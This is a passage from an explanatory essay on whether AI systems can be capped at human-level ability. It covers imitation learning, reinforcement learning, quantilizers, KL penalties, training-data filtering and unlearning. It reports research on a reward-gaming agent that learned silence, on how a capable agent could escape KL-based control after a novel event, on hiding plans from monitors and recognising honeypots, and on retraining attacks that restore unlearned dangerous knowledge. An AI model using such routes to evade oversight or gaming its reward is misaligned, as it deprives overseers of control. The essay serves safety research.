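A temperature of 1 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, and a temperature near 0 makes the model almost always choose the most probable option. Suppose that in some position 40% of weak players find the best move, and the other 60% divide evenly among six different mistakes. At temperature 1 the model finds the best move 40% of the time, like the players. At 0.5 it does so 73% of the time, and near 0 almost always. The effect is similar to having the players vote, so that their individual mistakes cancel out. Zhang and colleagues found that much of the benefit came from a small number of positions. Lowering the temperature raised the estimated chance of winning by about two percentage points per position on average, but by more than five in some.

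Voting can't remove a mistake that most people share. If 60% of the players had made the same mistake in a position, the model would make it every time at low temperature. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did no better than those players, and Zhang and colleagues think this is because stronger players' moves vary less. They suggest that a player rated 1000 is like a 1500 player who makes random errors, but that a 1500 player isn't like a 2000 player who makes random errors. They also caution that removing errors is no evidence that a model can devise solutions beyond any human expert.

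The gains were modest, but they matter to anyone who wants to cap a model by choosing whom it learns from. A developer who used only players rated up to 1000 to get a 1000-rated model would have overshot by about 450 points, and users could have caused this themselves by changing one setting.

The Maia chess programs, which McIlroy-Young and colleagues described in 2020, are a better example of aiming for a human level. Each version imitates players in a narrow band of ratings, such as 1100 to 1200 or 1900 to 2000. Zhang and colleagues used three versions as opponents to work out Stockfish's ratings. Imitation of this kind needs a huge record of people's work and a trustworthy rating for each person, and few activities other than chess have both. Even then, a program that copies a group's moves may not play at exactly their strength. If it always chose the group's most common move, it would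 benefit from the voting effect. Somebody could also later train it to win instead of to imitate.

### Rewarding results instead of resemblance

Reinforcement learning removes the imitation limit because the reward doesn't depend on what a person would have done. For mathematics and programming, developers often use "verifiable rewards", where a program scores each attempt 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. An unfamiliar method that produces the right answer gets the same reward as a textbook one.

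David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in their 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that AI would go beyond human knowledge by learning mostly from the results of its own actions. Silver had already helped build a Go program that became superhuman without studying any human games.

However, reinforcement learning can only strengthen behavior the model tries. If all its attempts at a problem fail, they all score 0, and training has nothing to reinforce. Researchers therefore disagree about whether reinforcement learning gives language models new abilities or only makes them use existing ones more reliably.

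Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue for the second view in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They use a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. If each attempt has an independent probability $p$ of success, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k.$$

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time will usually seem unable to solve it in one attempt, but it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

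Yue and colleagues compared several open-weight models, mostly with 7 to 32 billion parameters, before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the originals caught up and then overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of mathematical problems, the original 32-billion-parameter model was about 9 percentage points ahead at 128 attempts. In another experiment, training raised the single-attempt success rate on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5% but lowered the success rate within 256 attempts. Training seemed to make the models concentrate on the methods they already used most and drop others that occasionally worked.

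Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems the models could solve. On one set of school mathematics questions, the original model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 problems it got right.

Researchers have found that distillation can extend the range of problems a model can solve. In distillation, a developer trains a model on a stronger model's worked answers, and the weaker model can learn methods it could not use before. A model below the cap could therefore exceed it by learning from a model above it.

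Later studies have found support for both views. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that reinforcement learning raised the one-attempt score of Qwen3-14B, an open-weight model, by 2.1 percentage points but lowered its score with 64 attempts from 66.7% to 63.3%. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026), by contrast, found that a trained tool-using agent's lead over the original grew as both got more attempts, mainly because the trained agent had become better at using the information it looked up. Yue and colleagues had themselves suggested that repeated interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that the order of the training problems can also extend a model's abilities beyond those of the original.

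A survey of the dispute, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), concludes that the effect of reinforcement learning depends on how close the original model is to solving the task. Training mostly makes the model more reliable on tasks it can already solve, but it may produce new behaviour on tasks at the edge of its ability.

A capability cap would have to count gains in reliability as well as new abilities. Small gains in accuracy at each step multiply over a long task, so a model that has only become more reliable may finish work that the original could almost never finish. OpenAI's o3 had almost the same pretraining loss as GPT-4o but scored 22 points higher on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. That increase would count toward a cap whether it came from new abilities or greater reliability.

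### A proof that nobody had written

In December 2026, an AI system solved a famous mathematical problem whose answer no one could have put in its training data. The problem is about operators, rules that move the points of a space in a linear way. A subspace is invariant if the operator sends every point in it to another point in it. In an ordinary finite-dimensional space with complex coordinates, every operator has some direction that it only stretches or rotates in place, so the set of points along that direction is invariant. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded operator on an infinite-dimensional Hilbert space, the usual setting for quantum mechanics, also has an invariant subspace other than the zero point and the whole space. (The space must be complex and separable, meaning roughly that a countable list of directions is enough to describe it.)

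An internal version of Anthropic's Claude solved the invariant subspace problem by constructing an operator that has no nontrivial invariant subspace. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that the proof is five pages long and passed a machine check. In a separate check, Go Check Yourself rebuilt the formal proof and ran it through three proof checkers (*GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem*, 2026). The auditors also confirmed that the proof covers Hilbert spaces, not just the more general Banach spaces, for which mathematicians already had counterexamples.

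This solution shows that a model that learned from human writing can discover something people haven't. The model couldn't have copied it, and a vote among earlier human attempts wouldn't have produced it. But the solution used concepts that mathematicians had developed over many decades, so models may still be unable to invent such concepts themselves. The result also doesn't settle how much of the model's skill came from pretraining and how much from reinforcement learning.

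### Choosing among human actions

Even if imitation doesn't limit a system's ability, it might keep its behaviour within familiar bounds. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed a design of this kind that she called a quantilizer. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes it as a compromise between a person and a machine that always takes the highest-scoring action. It works in three steps:

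1. List the possible actions and give each one the probability $D(a)$ that a person would take it.
2. Rank the actions by how well they serve the goal the designers have specified.
3. Keep the best-ranked actions that together make up a fraction $q$ of the probability, and choose among them at random in proportion to $D(a)$.

With $q = 1$, this is plain imitation. As $q$ shrinks, the system comes closer to always choosing the highest-scoring action a person might conceivably take.

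The purpose is to limit harm that the designers forgot to include in the goal. Let $c(a) \ge 0$ be the cost of that harm for action $a$, and let $Q(a)$ be the probability that the quantilizer chooses $a$. Because it keeps only a fraction $q$ of the original probability, it has to scale up what remains by $1/q$. No action becomes more likely than that, so $Q(a) \le D(a)/q$, and therefore

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \le \frac{1}{q}\sum_a D(a)\,c(a).$$

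The expected damage from a quantilizer's action is at most $1/q$ times what it would be if a person had acted, or 100 times when $q = 0.01$. If a person's action does $50 of unforeseen damage on average, the quantilizer's does at most $5,000 on average. It can reach that figure only if all the damage comes from actions in the top 1%.

A factor of 100 is less reassuring when the harm is a rare disaster. If one human action in a million would be catastrophic, up to one quantilizer action in 10,000 could be. Over 10,000 separate decisions, a person would have about a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, while the quantilizer could have up to about a 63% chance. The bound is also much weaker if the harm comes from a combination of actions. Two decisions that are harmless alone but disastrous together could be up to $100^2$, or 10,000, times as likely as with a person. Designers could avoid this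 by having the system choose whole plans instead of single actions, but it would then have far less freedom to improve on what people do.

A quantilizer might not stay at human level either. Its choices are roughly as good as the best of a hundred human suggestions, and those gains can add up over a long task. Someone who always played the best of a hundred amateurs' chess moves would play better than an amateur. A quantilizer also isn't strictly a capability cap, because the part that ranks the actions can be as capable as its designers like. Anyone who removed the rule for choosing among those actions would get a system that maximises its score.

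### Where the guarantee fails

The bound is only useful if the average human cost is small. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, spells out what else it requires. He writes the designers' true goal as the stated goal $U$ plus an unstated part $I$. If $I$ can only reduce the total, and costs people no more than $k$ on average, then the quantilizer's expected result is at least

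$$\mathbb{E}_Q[U] - \frac{k}{q}.$$

If the unstated part can be positive or negative without limit, the guarantee no longer holds. Ordinary actions might have large good and bad side effects that cancel out on average, and the quantilizer could keep the bad ones while losing the good.

Carey also tried quantilizers in three simulated tasks in which the stated goal was slightly wrong. In a pinball game, for example, a system could score points indefinitely by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The quantilizers did better than systems trained to maximise the stated score in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation only in a task where a simulated robot had to hop forwards, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. One of those two was the pinball game, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. In practice, a quantilizer has to learn human behaviour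 from limited examples, so the theory applies only approximately.

The need to learn what people would do is also the basis of an objection to a more common method. AI companies often add a penalty to reinforcement learning when a model's behaviour moves too far from that of the pretrained model, which they treat as a rough imitation of people. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a trained system $\pi$ and an imitator $\beta$, it is

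$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \beta) = \sum_a \pi(a) \ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\beta(a)}.$$

The penalty becomes large when the system often does something the imitator would hardly ever do. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to the imitator doesn't guarantee staying close to people. Suppose people never take a certain action, but the imitator, being uncertain, gives it a probability of 0.1%. A system that behaves exactly like the imitator gets no penalty, yet it takes that action about one time in a thousand.

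The gap matters most in new situations. Cohen and colleagues analyse an ideal imitator that considers every possible explanation of human behaviour and favours simple ones. For each explanation that fits the data, there is another that makes identical predictions until some unprecedented event and then predicts that the person will do whatever earns the most reward. If this second explanation takes $\Delta$ more bits to describe, the imitator gives it at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the weight of the first. More examples from before the event can't change that ratio, because both explanations predict them equally well. A capable agent could wait for the event, accept a one-off penalty of about $\Delta$ bits, and then pursue reward freely. As training data grows, the simplest event that is still unprecedented does become more complex, but extremely slowly.

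Cohen and colleagues tested part of this argument with Mixtral, an open-weight language model. They trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation and rewarded it when the student's replies sounded positive. Mixtral wrote the student's lines and also served as the imitator. The agent had a KL budget of 10 or 20 nats (units of KL divergence measured with natural logarithms) for the whole conversation. With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing in return. Each empty reply earned a neutral score and left room for many more scores in the same conversation. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which the imitator predicted more silence.

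The agent with a budget of 10 nats also moved towards silence. That budget is roughly enough for the agent to always do something the imitator would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that a teacher keeps ignoring the student like this in even one of 22,000 real conversations. GPT-3.5, used as the judge, rated the original Mixtral's teaching above the 20-nat agent's in about 89% of comparisons.

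A silent teacher isn't catastrophic, and the experiment didn't test whether an agent would wait for a new situation to escape control. The theorem also concerns an ideal imitator that nobody can build. Still, quantilizers would have the same weakness if $D$ came from a learned model. They would do at most $1/q$ times as much harm as the imitator, which might do much more harm than a person.

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do". Their imitator would keep several plausible explanations of human behaviour and give each action the lowest probability it has under any of them. If one of the explanations was correct, an action that people would never take would get a probability of zero. When the explanations' predictions differed too much for the system to act, it would ask a person for help. Nobody knows how to build a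 practical version. Cohen and colleagues expect that such an imitator could still be "decently-superhuman", so even if it worked, it would prevent particular disasters without holding the system at human level.

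## Whether leaving out training data keeps abilities out

Developers also choose the text that a model learns from. A model can't recall a fact that none of its training text contains, so leaving out everything on a dangerous subject might keep the model from learning about it. Experiments show that this works fairly well for facts and does little harm to the model's performance on other subjects. But a human-level cap would also have to limit reasoning, planning and programming, and models learn much of these skills from text on every subject.

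### How a filter works

To filter training data, a developer usually goes through five steps.

1. **Define the subject.** The developer collects examples of the text to leave out, along with harmless text on neighbouring subjects.
2. **Score the training text.** A keyword list or a small model called a classifier estimates how likely each document, or each token, is to belong to the subject.
3. **Remove or mask.** The developer deletes whatever scores above a threshold. Another option is to mask the unwanted tokens, which means keeping them as context but not training the model to predict them.
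4. **Train.** The developer trains one model from scratch on the filtered text and another on the full text.
5. **Test.** The filtered model should do worse than the other on the unwanted subject and about as well on everything else.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters, which they trained on 550 billion tokens. They wanted to keep out facts about viruses and genetic engineering that are fairly harmless in themselves but related to biological weapons. A language model picked 6,178 technical terms out of about 15,000 scientific papers. The strict filter dropped every document that contained at least two of these terms, or about 8% of the pretraining documents. A milder filter passed those documents to a classifier, which kept the ones it judged harmless. Even with the classifier at every stage, filtering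 added less than 1% to the computation.

The keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents in one test set, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The strict filter therefore removed a lot of ordinary science, though this did little harm to the model's general ability.

| Test | No filter | Strict filter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unwanted facts, with four answers to choose from | 43.0% | 35.4% |
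| Unwanted facts, with each answer rated separately | 36.3% | 24.4% |
| Average of four general tests | 56.1% | 55.5% |

Random guessing would score about 25% on the test of unwanted facts, and the filtered model did no better when it rated each answer separately. It scored higher when it saw all four answers together, which may partly reflect skill at taking tests. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original version of the test, so O'Brien and colleagues had already removed the questions that other models could answer from the choices alone.

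The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models whose developers had suppressed the knowledge after training. Training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't bring the knowledge back either.

However, the filtered models could still use the missing facts when given them. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions that a non-expert could answer only by reading the summary of a scientific paper. The filtered models did well when the prompt included the summary. A second safeguard, which disrupts a model's internal processing of the subject, stopped them from using the summary. But no combination of safeguards worked when an attacker retrained the model and also supplied the summary.

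### Filtering words instead of documents

An otherwise harmless document may contain a few dangerous sentences, and a model can learn from very little text. Rathi and Radford (2026) note in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up some basic French from occasional scraps of it in English training documents.

They therefore filtered individual tokens. They used medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject, tried to preserve ability in biology, and trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. For the same loss of medical ability, token filtering reduced ability in biology less than document filtering did. The largest filtered models scored near chance on two medical exams, and one of these models wrote that "bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

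Rathi and Radford also measured the effect of filtering as an equivalent reduction in training computation. With document filtering, their largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about a thirtieth of the computation. With token filtering, the fraction was less than one seven-thousandth.

This slowdown grew with model size, but that doesn't mean that larger filtered models know less medicine. Suppose the loss on medical text is proportional to $C^{-\alpha}$ without filtering and to $C^{-\beta}$ with it, where $C$ is training compute and $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$. An unfiltered model can then match the filtered one with compute proportional to $C^{\beta/\alpha}$, so the slowdown is proportional to

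$$\frac{C}{C^{\beta/\alpha}} = C^{\,1-\beta/\alpha}.$$

If $\beta$ is half of $\alpha$, using 100 times as much compute makes the slowdown ten times as large, but the filtered model still improves as much as an unfiltered one would with ten times the compute.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) found this pattern in models that learn from protein sequences instead of words. They left viral proteins out of the training data and tested how well the models predicted the effects of mutations in those proteins. From the smallest model to the largest, which has 3 billion parameters, scores rose by 0.196 without the filter and by 0.071 with it. So the filter slowed the improvement that came with size but didn't stop it. At the largest size, it clearly impaired predictions for retroviruses, the family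 that includes HIV, but hardly affected those for the influenza family.

Even good filters make mistakes. When Rathi and Radford deliberately corrupted some of their labels, a small rise in the error rate made the filter much less effective. A developer can compensate by removing more borderline text, but the model then loses more of its ordinary skills. Rathi and Radford also warn that much larger models might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples that get past the filter.

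### Confining a subject to removable parts

Another approach is to let the model learn the subject, but only in parameters that the developer deletes after training. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) does this by blocking some of the parameter changes, together called the gradient, that training software calculates after each batch of text. Text on the chosen subject then affects only the parameters that will be deleted.

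The method can work even when the labels miss some of the relevant text. In one experiment, Cloud and colleagues labelled only the word "California" and confined what the model learned about it to a single number in the model's internal signals. That number also came to represent Oregon, Texas and Sacramento, which they had not labelled. Once the reserved part is useful for a subject, the model tends to use it for related text too, and so to learn less about the subject elsewhere. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption. When they labelled only some of the unwanted stories in a collection of children's stories, their method removed more of the unwanted knowledge than filtering did, though it also made the model worse at the other stories.

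In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) refined the technique and called their version selective gradient masking. They trained a small model on stories in English and Spanish and reserved about 3% of each layer for Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text unlabelled, so 144 million tokens of it went through ordinary training. After they deleted the reserved part, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model learns from 965,000 tokens, or 0.7% of the unlabelled amount. Filtering with the same labels would have left all 144 million tokens in the training data.

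In a second test, Shilov and colleagues removed biology knowledge from a model trained on Wikipedia. Their method removed more of it than filtering did at the same level of general ability, but general training took about 5% more computation. The models had at most 254 million parameters, tiny by current standards.

Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, tested a similar design at up to 5 billion parameters. They gave a model separate modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. An operator can switch any of them off, so a hospital could have the virology module while the public does not. Switching a module off worked about as well as filtering when the labels were accurate, and far better when they were incomplete. One training run can provide many versions of a model, whereas filtering requires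 a new run for each.

### How easily a model can learn what it missed

Leaving text out makes a subject harder to teach a model later, but estimates of how much harder vary enormously. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training text of a model with about a billion parameters. Training on about 100,000 tokens of medical text was enough to bring it level with an unfiltered model.

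| Study | Subject left out by filtering | Effect of further training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| O'Brien and colleagues | Facts related to biological weapons | Filter resisted up to 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology articles on Wikipedia | 85 million tokens undid it |
| Glarou and Jaggi | Medical documents | 0.10 million tokens undid it |
| Maiwald and colleagues | Viral proteins | $47–79 of chip time undid it |

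These figures measure different things because each study used its own subject, training text and definition of recovery. Glarou and Jaggi also searched for the settings that let an attacker recover the knowledge fastest. But even the strongest result shows only weak protection against someone with a suitable dataset. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that one of the retraining runs in *Deep Ignorance* would cost about $50.

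An attacker may find it harder to get the dataset than to pay for the chips. O'Brien and colleagues point out that the dataset and test questions they used cost more than $200,000 to make, even though the material covers relatively harmless facts. An attacker who needed real weapons knowledge might have to hire experts.

To make relearning harder, Glarou and Jaggi kept the filter and, after every 50 ordinary training steps, added one step that made the model worse at predicting medical documents. Relearning then took 2.09 million tokens, about 20 times as many as with filtering alone, but still only 0.01% of the text in the model's original training.

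Even a perfect filter doesn't guarantee that a model will be slow to learn the missing material later. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) shows theoretically that with complete filtering, a model's parameters contain no information about the particular harmful examples left out. But the model's other training may have given it concepts that make those examples easy to learn. Similarly, someone who has studied chemistry but never read about explosives would need far less teaching about them than someone who has studied neither.

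### What developers filter now

Rathi and Radford say that most leading AI companies do some basic filtering for safety. In a post on its alignment research, Anthropic describes using a classifier to find potentially harmful text, removing it and training models from scratch on the rest. This reduced the models' harmful knowledge without reducing their other capabilities. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a more limited filter, which removed sexual content and sensitive personal data. The model's developer plans to add filters for individual harms later.

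It is hard to judge how well companies' filters work. O'Brien and colleagues found in 2025 that several developers mentioned filtering, but none said precisely what they had removed, how much they had removed, or how they had checked the result.

Developers also have a reason not to remove too much training data. Mohri (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that with enough computation, models did best with no filter for low-quality text. The experiments didn't test removing text on dangerous subjects, but they suggest that a company with plenty of chips and limited text would lose some performance by leaving out a large share of that text.

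### Missing knowledge and missing ability

All these filters remove text about a particular subject. A human-level cap has to limit how well a system can reason, plan and solve problems, and examples of those abilities are spread across text on many subjects. Recipes list steps in order, court judgments explain how evidence was weighed, and detective stories show someone reasoning from effects back to causes. A filter that removed every example of planning or inference would leave hardly any text.

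In the test with supplied summaries, the filtered models lacked the facts but could still read a passage, find what mattered and answer a question about it. An agent that can search the web might therefore find the missing facts and use them, unless its operators also control what it can look up.

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on scientific facts because these are precise and come from a small share of documents. They contrast facts with tendencies such as writing abusively, which need no special knowledge and which filtering has been much less successful at preventing. Reasoning is an ability, not a tendency, but models can learn it from almost anywhere, as they can abusiveness.

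Roland and colleagues' Lisp module is a useful test case because programming involves both knowledge and ability. Their main training text had no Lisp but plenty of code in other languages. Switching the module off removed most of what the model had learned about Lisp, but was not meant to remove skills used in every programming language, such as breaking a problem into parts. A capable model may still be able to learn Lisp from a manual, as a capable programmer who has never seen the language can.

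Even when an ability seems to belong to one subject, a model may learn it from other material. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, found that models trained on no unsafe images still produced some, even after the researchers removed every picture that any of their judges found suspicious. Cloud and colleagues expect a similar problem with biological weapons. A model might learn enough from general biology to help someone make one, and a filter broad enough to prevent that could make the model useless for biology.

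Filtering before pretraining also does not limit what a model learns afterwards. A model pretrained without any text on writing efficient programs could still learn to write them through reinforcement learning that rewards programs for running fast.

### Models that know nothing after a certain date

Researchers have built models that learn only from old texts, which leaves out whole fields at once. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) describes one of the largest, Talkie, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1930, including books, newspapers, patents and scientific journals. Asking a modern model to pretend that it is 1930 isn't a good substitute, because its later knowledge can still affect its answers.

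Such a model could help researchers distinguish missing knowledge from missing ability. Its training text would contain plenty of mathematics and argument but nothing about programming a modern computer. If it could write working programs after researchers gave it a programming manual, it had lacked only the knowledge. Researchers could also test whether it could work out later discoveries from what scientists knew in 1930. Genewein and colleagues' thought experiment about training on pre-Newtonian science is a more extreme version of this test.

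A success would be weak evidence if modern knowledge had leaked into the training text. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes a test for leaks in which researchers ask a model about 2,344 historical events. Correct answers about events after the model's cutoff date suggest a leak. Talkie's builders avoided using modern AI to transcribe old pages because it can insert present-day facts.

If Talkie couldn't learn to program, that result would be harder to interpret, because the reason might be its size or the amount of text it learned from rather than the cutoff date. Talkie learned from about half as much text as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, which were themselves small.

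Whatever the results of these tests, knowing nothing from after 1930 wouldn't keep a system's reasoning below human level. People who grew up with only texts written by then built the first programmable computers within about two decades.

### Withholding a few enabling subjects

A supporter of capping could accept all this and still argue that a system that reasons well would be safe if it lacked something every catastrophic plan requires, such as knowledge of computers, genetics and explosives. One reader of Bostrom's book wanted to withhold such knowledge.

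Rathi and Radford suggest also withholding data about how people test and monitor AI. A model that had never learned about honeypots, which are fake opportunities to misbehave set up by testers, might be worse at recognising one and at hiding its plans from software that reads its reasoning. This would help people keep control of a system with superhuman skill in other fields, at least until it worked out for itself that people might be monitoring it.

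Missing knowledge can also make harmful plans easier to notice. Rathi and Radford expect that an advanced model without the relevant facts would have to reason at length before it could act, which would give monitoring software more reasoning to check. If the model had to search for the facts, its operators could log or block the searches. O'Brien and colleagues suggest giving a model access to a database of sensitive facts only when it is working for trusted users.

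These measures work best when the developer controls the system and its tools, and offer much less protection once anyone can download a model and retrain it. They also depend on finding subjects that are necessary for dangerous plans but not for ordinary work. Few legitimate users need advice on making a virus more infectious, so withholding it affects few of them. Hacking and AI research are harder to separate from ordinary work because both depend on programming.

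## Whether an ability can be removed after training

Filtering can't remove a dangerous ability from a finished model, and starting again on filtered text would cost about as much as the first training run. A cheaper alternative is unlearning, which changes the trained model so that it loses chosen knowledge or skills. Unlearning seems well suited to a cap because the developer could measure the model first and then remove only what was over the limit, but a model can stop showing an ability without losing it.

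### Suppression and removal

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Suppose one copy of the training text says that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, which is correct, and another copy is identical except that it says 1949. Models that learn from the two copies will end up with slightly different parameters. An unlearning method has removed the fact if nobody can tell from the parameters afterwards which copy a model learned from. If $Y$ is the answer in the training text, $\theta$ the trained parameters and $U(\theta)$ the parameters after unlearning, removal means that

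$$I(U(\theta);\,Y) = 0,$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Suppression is weaker than removal because the fact stays in the model's parameters, as it does after refusal training, and someone might recover it with a little retraining.

### Representation misdirection

*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of dangerous knowledge and an unlearning method that later studies often use for comparison. The test, called the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. Experts wrote questions about knowledge that is close to what an attacker would need but not itself sensitive. The public test leaves out 122 biology questions that were too sensitive to publish. One model scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before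 and after unlearning, which suggests that the public test is a reasonable substitute for more sensitive questions.

The method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), acts on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer passes to the next. The developer picks a layer and a random direction $u$, which stays fixed, and trains the model to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in \text{unwanted}} \lVert h_t - c\,u \rVert^2}_{\text{forget}} \;+\; \alpha\,\underbrace{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{t \in \text{other}} \lVert h_t - h_t^{0} \rVert^2}_{\text{retain}}.$$

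Here $h_t$ is the layer's activation at token $t$, $h_t^0$ is the activation an untouched copy of the model produces at the same token, and $n$ and $m$ are the numbers of tokens in the two kinds of text.

The forget term is small when the layer produces activations close to $c\,u$ for every token of unwanted text. The constant $c$ makes these activations unusually large, and Li and colleagues' experiments suggest that later layers have trouble processing them. The retain term keeps activations on other text, here Wikipedia articles, close to those of the original model. Without it, training could make the forget term small by making the layer produce $c\,u$ for all text, which would ruin the model. The weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two terms. Training changes the parameters of only three layers.

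Li and colleagues applied RMU to the biology and cybersecurity knowledge of three open-weight models. They didn't apply it to chemistry because they weren't sure the benefit would outweigh the loss of general ability. MMLU, in the last column, is an exam-style test on many subjects. Guessing would score 25% on all three tests.

| Model | Biology | Cybersecurity | MMLU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7% → 31.2% | 44.0% → 28.2% | 58.1% → 57.1% |
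| Yi-34B | 75.3% → 30.7% | 49.7% → 29.0% | 72.6% → 70.6% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8% → 34.0% | 52.0% → 30.8% | 68.2% → 67.1% |

The MMLU average fell only slightly, but scores in neighbouring subjects fell much more. Zephyr-7B maintained its performance in college biology and computer science but did far worse on introductory virology and computer security, which legitimate users also need.

The knowledge seemed hard to recover. An automated search for prompts that would break the model's safeguards succeeded on the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps, but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps. However, that experiment used only two questions, and Li and colleagues conceded that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", since it changes so few layers. They intended it mainly for companies that keep their models on their own servers, where outsiders can't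 retrain them, and can apply unlearning as the last step.

### Retraining on some facts to bring back others

Deeb and Roger tested whether unlearned facts were still in a model's parameters by retraining the model on some of the facts and testing it on the others. Retraining it on all of them wouldn't have shown this, because the retraining might simply teach them again. In one experiment, they had the model unlearn the dates of major twentieth-century events, retrained it on four-fifths of the dates and tested it on the remaining fifth. Knowing when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so a large improvement on the dates left out of the retraining would have to come from information still in the model.

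They compared the unlearned model with the original after giving both the same retraining:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model on the held-out facts}}{\text{accuracy of the original model on the held-out facts}}.$$

For three unlearning methods, including RMU, and three sets of facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88%. This slightly exaggerates the recovery, because a model that had lost all the facts would still get a quarter of the questions right by guessing. If the original model scored 70%, a recovery rate of 88% would mean a score of about 62%, while guessing alone would give a rate of 36%. After correcting for guessing, the unlearned model would have recovered about 81% of what the original knew.

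Deeb and Roger also checked that the test could detect knowledge they knew was there. They taught a model random birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, then suppressed some of the birthdays by changing only the second half. Accuracy on the suppressed birthdays fell to 35%, and retraining on some of them brought accuracy on the others back to 83%. A model that had never learned any of the birthdays got no higher than about 31%.

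The likely explanation is that unlearning mostly teaches a model a general habit of not answering on a subject, so breaking the habit for some facts breaks it for the rest. The test could miss facts that an unlearning method had hidden one by one in different parts of the model. It also only works with facts that give no clues about each other, so, as Deeb and Roger point out, it is unsuitable for skills such as programming.

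*Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) compared eight unlearning methods on one 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers tried to restore the biology knowledge tested by the WMDP benchmark, first through prompts alone and then by tampering with the model's activations or parameters. The table gives the score after the most successful attempt of each kind. MT-Bench measures the quality of longer answers in conversation.

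| Method | Biology after unlearning | After prompts | After tampering | MMLU | MT-Bench (out of 10) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 64% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 59% | 6.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 61% | 7.6 |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% | 63% | 7.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 52% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 54% | 1.2 |

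People who could only write prompts couldn't recover most of the knowledge, but people who could retrain the model got it back within 16 steps of further training. Only TAR, a method designed to resist tampering, held up well, and it left the model barely able to hold a conversation. The results therefore support Li and colleagues' distinction between models that companies host and models that anyone can download. They don't settle whether a company could rely on suppression against its own staff, a thief who copied the parameters, or an AI agent with access to its training system.

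O'Brien and colleagues' finding that filtering holds up better than post-training suppression also applies to RMU. When Shilov and colleagues retrained small models on the missing biology, RMU failed within 50 steps, while strict filtering and their own method of confining the subject to removable parameters lasted for 350. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, Rathi and Radford found that undoing token removal took 13 times as much text as undoing RMU, though undoing document filtering took only 1.5 times as much. RMU's disadvantage grew with model size, so it may be greater still in much larger models.

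### What has improved since 2024

Researchers now have a partial explanation of why unlearning is so easy to reverse. According to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, one common method leaves the model at a "sharp" minimum, where small changes to the parameters are enough to bring the knowledge back. Newer methods train against the worst small change they can find. In general form, they look for parameters $\theta$ that achieve

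$$\min_{\theta}\Big[\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \rho} F(\theta+\delta) + \lambda R(\theta)\Big],$$

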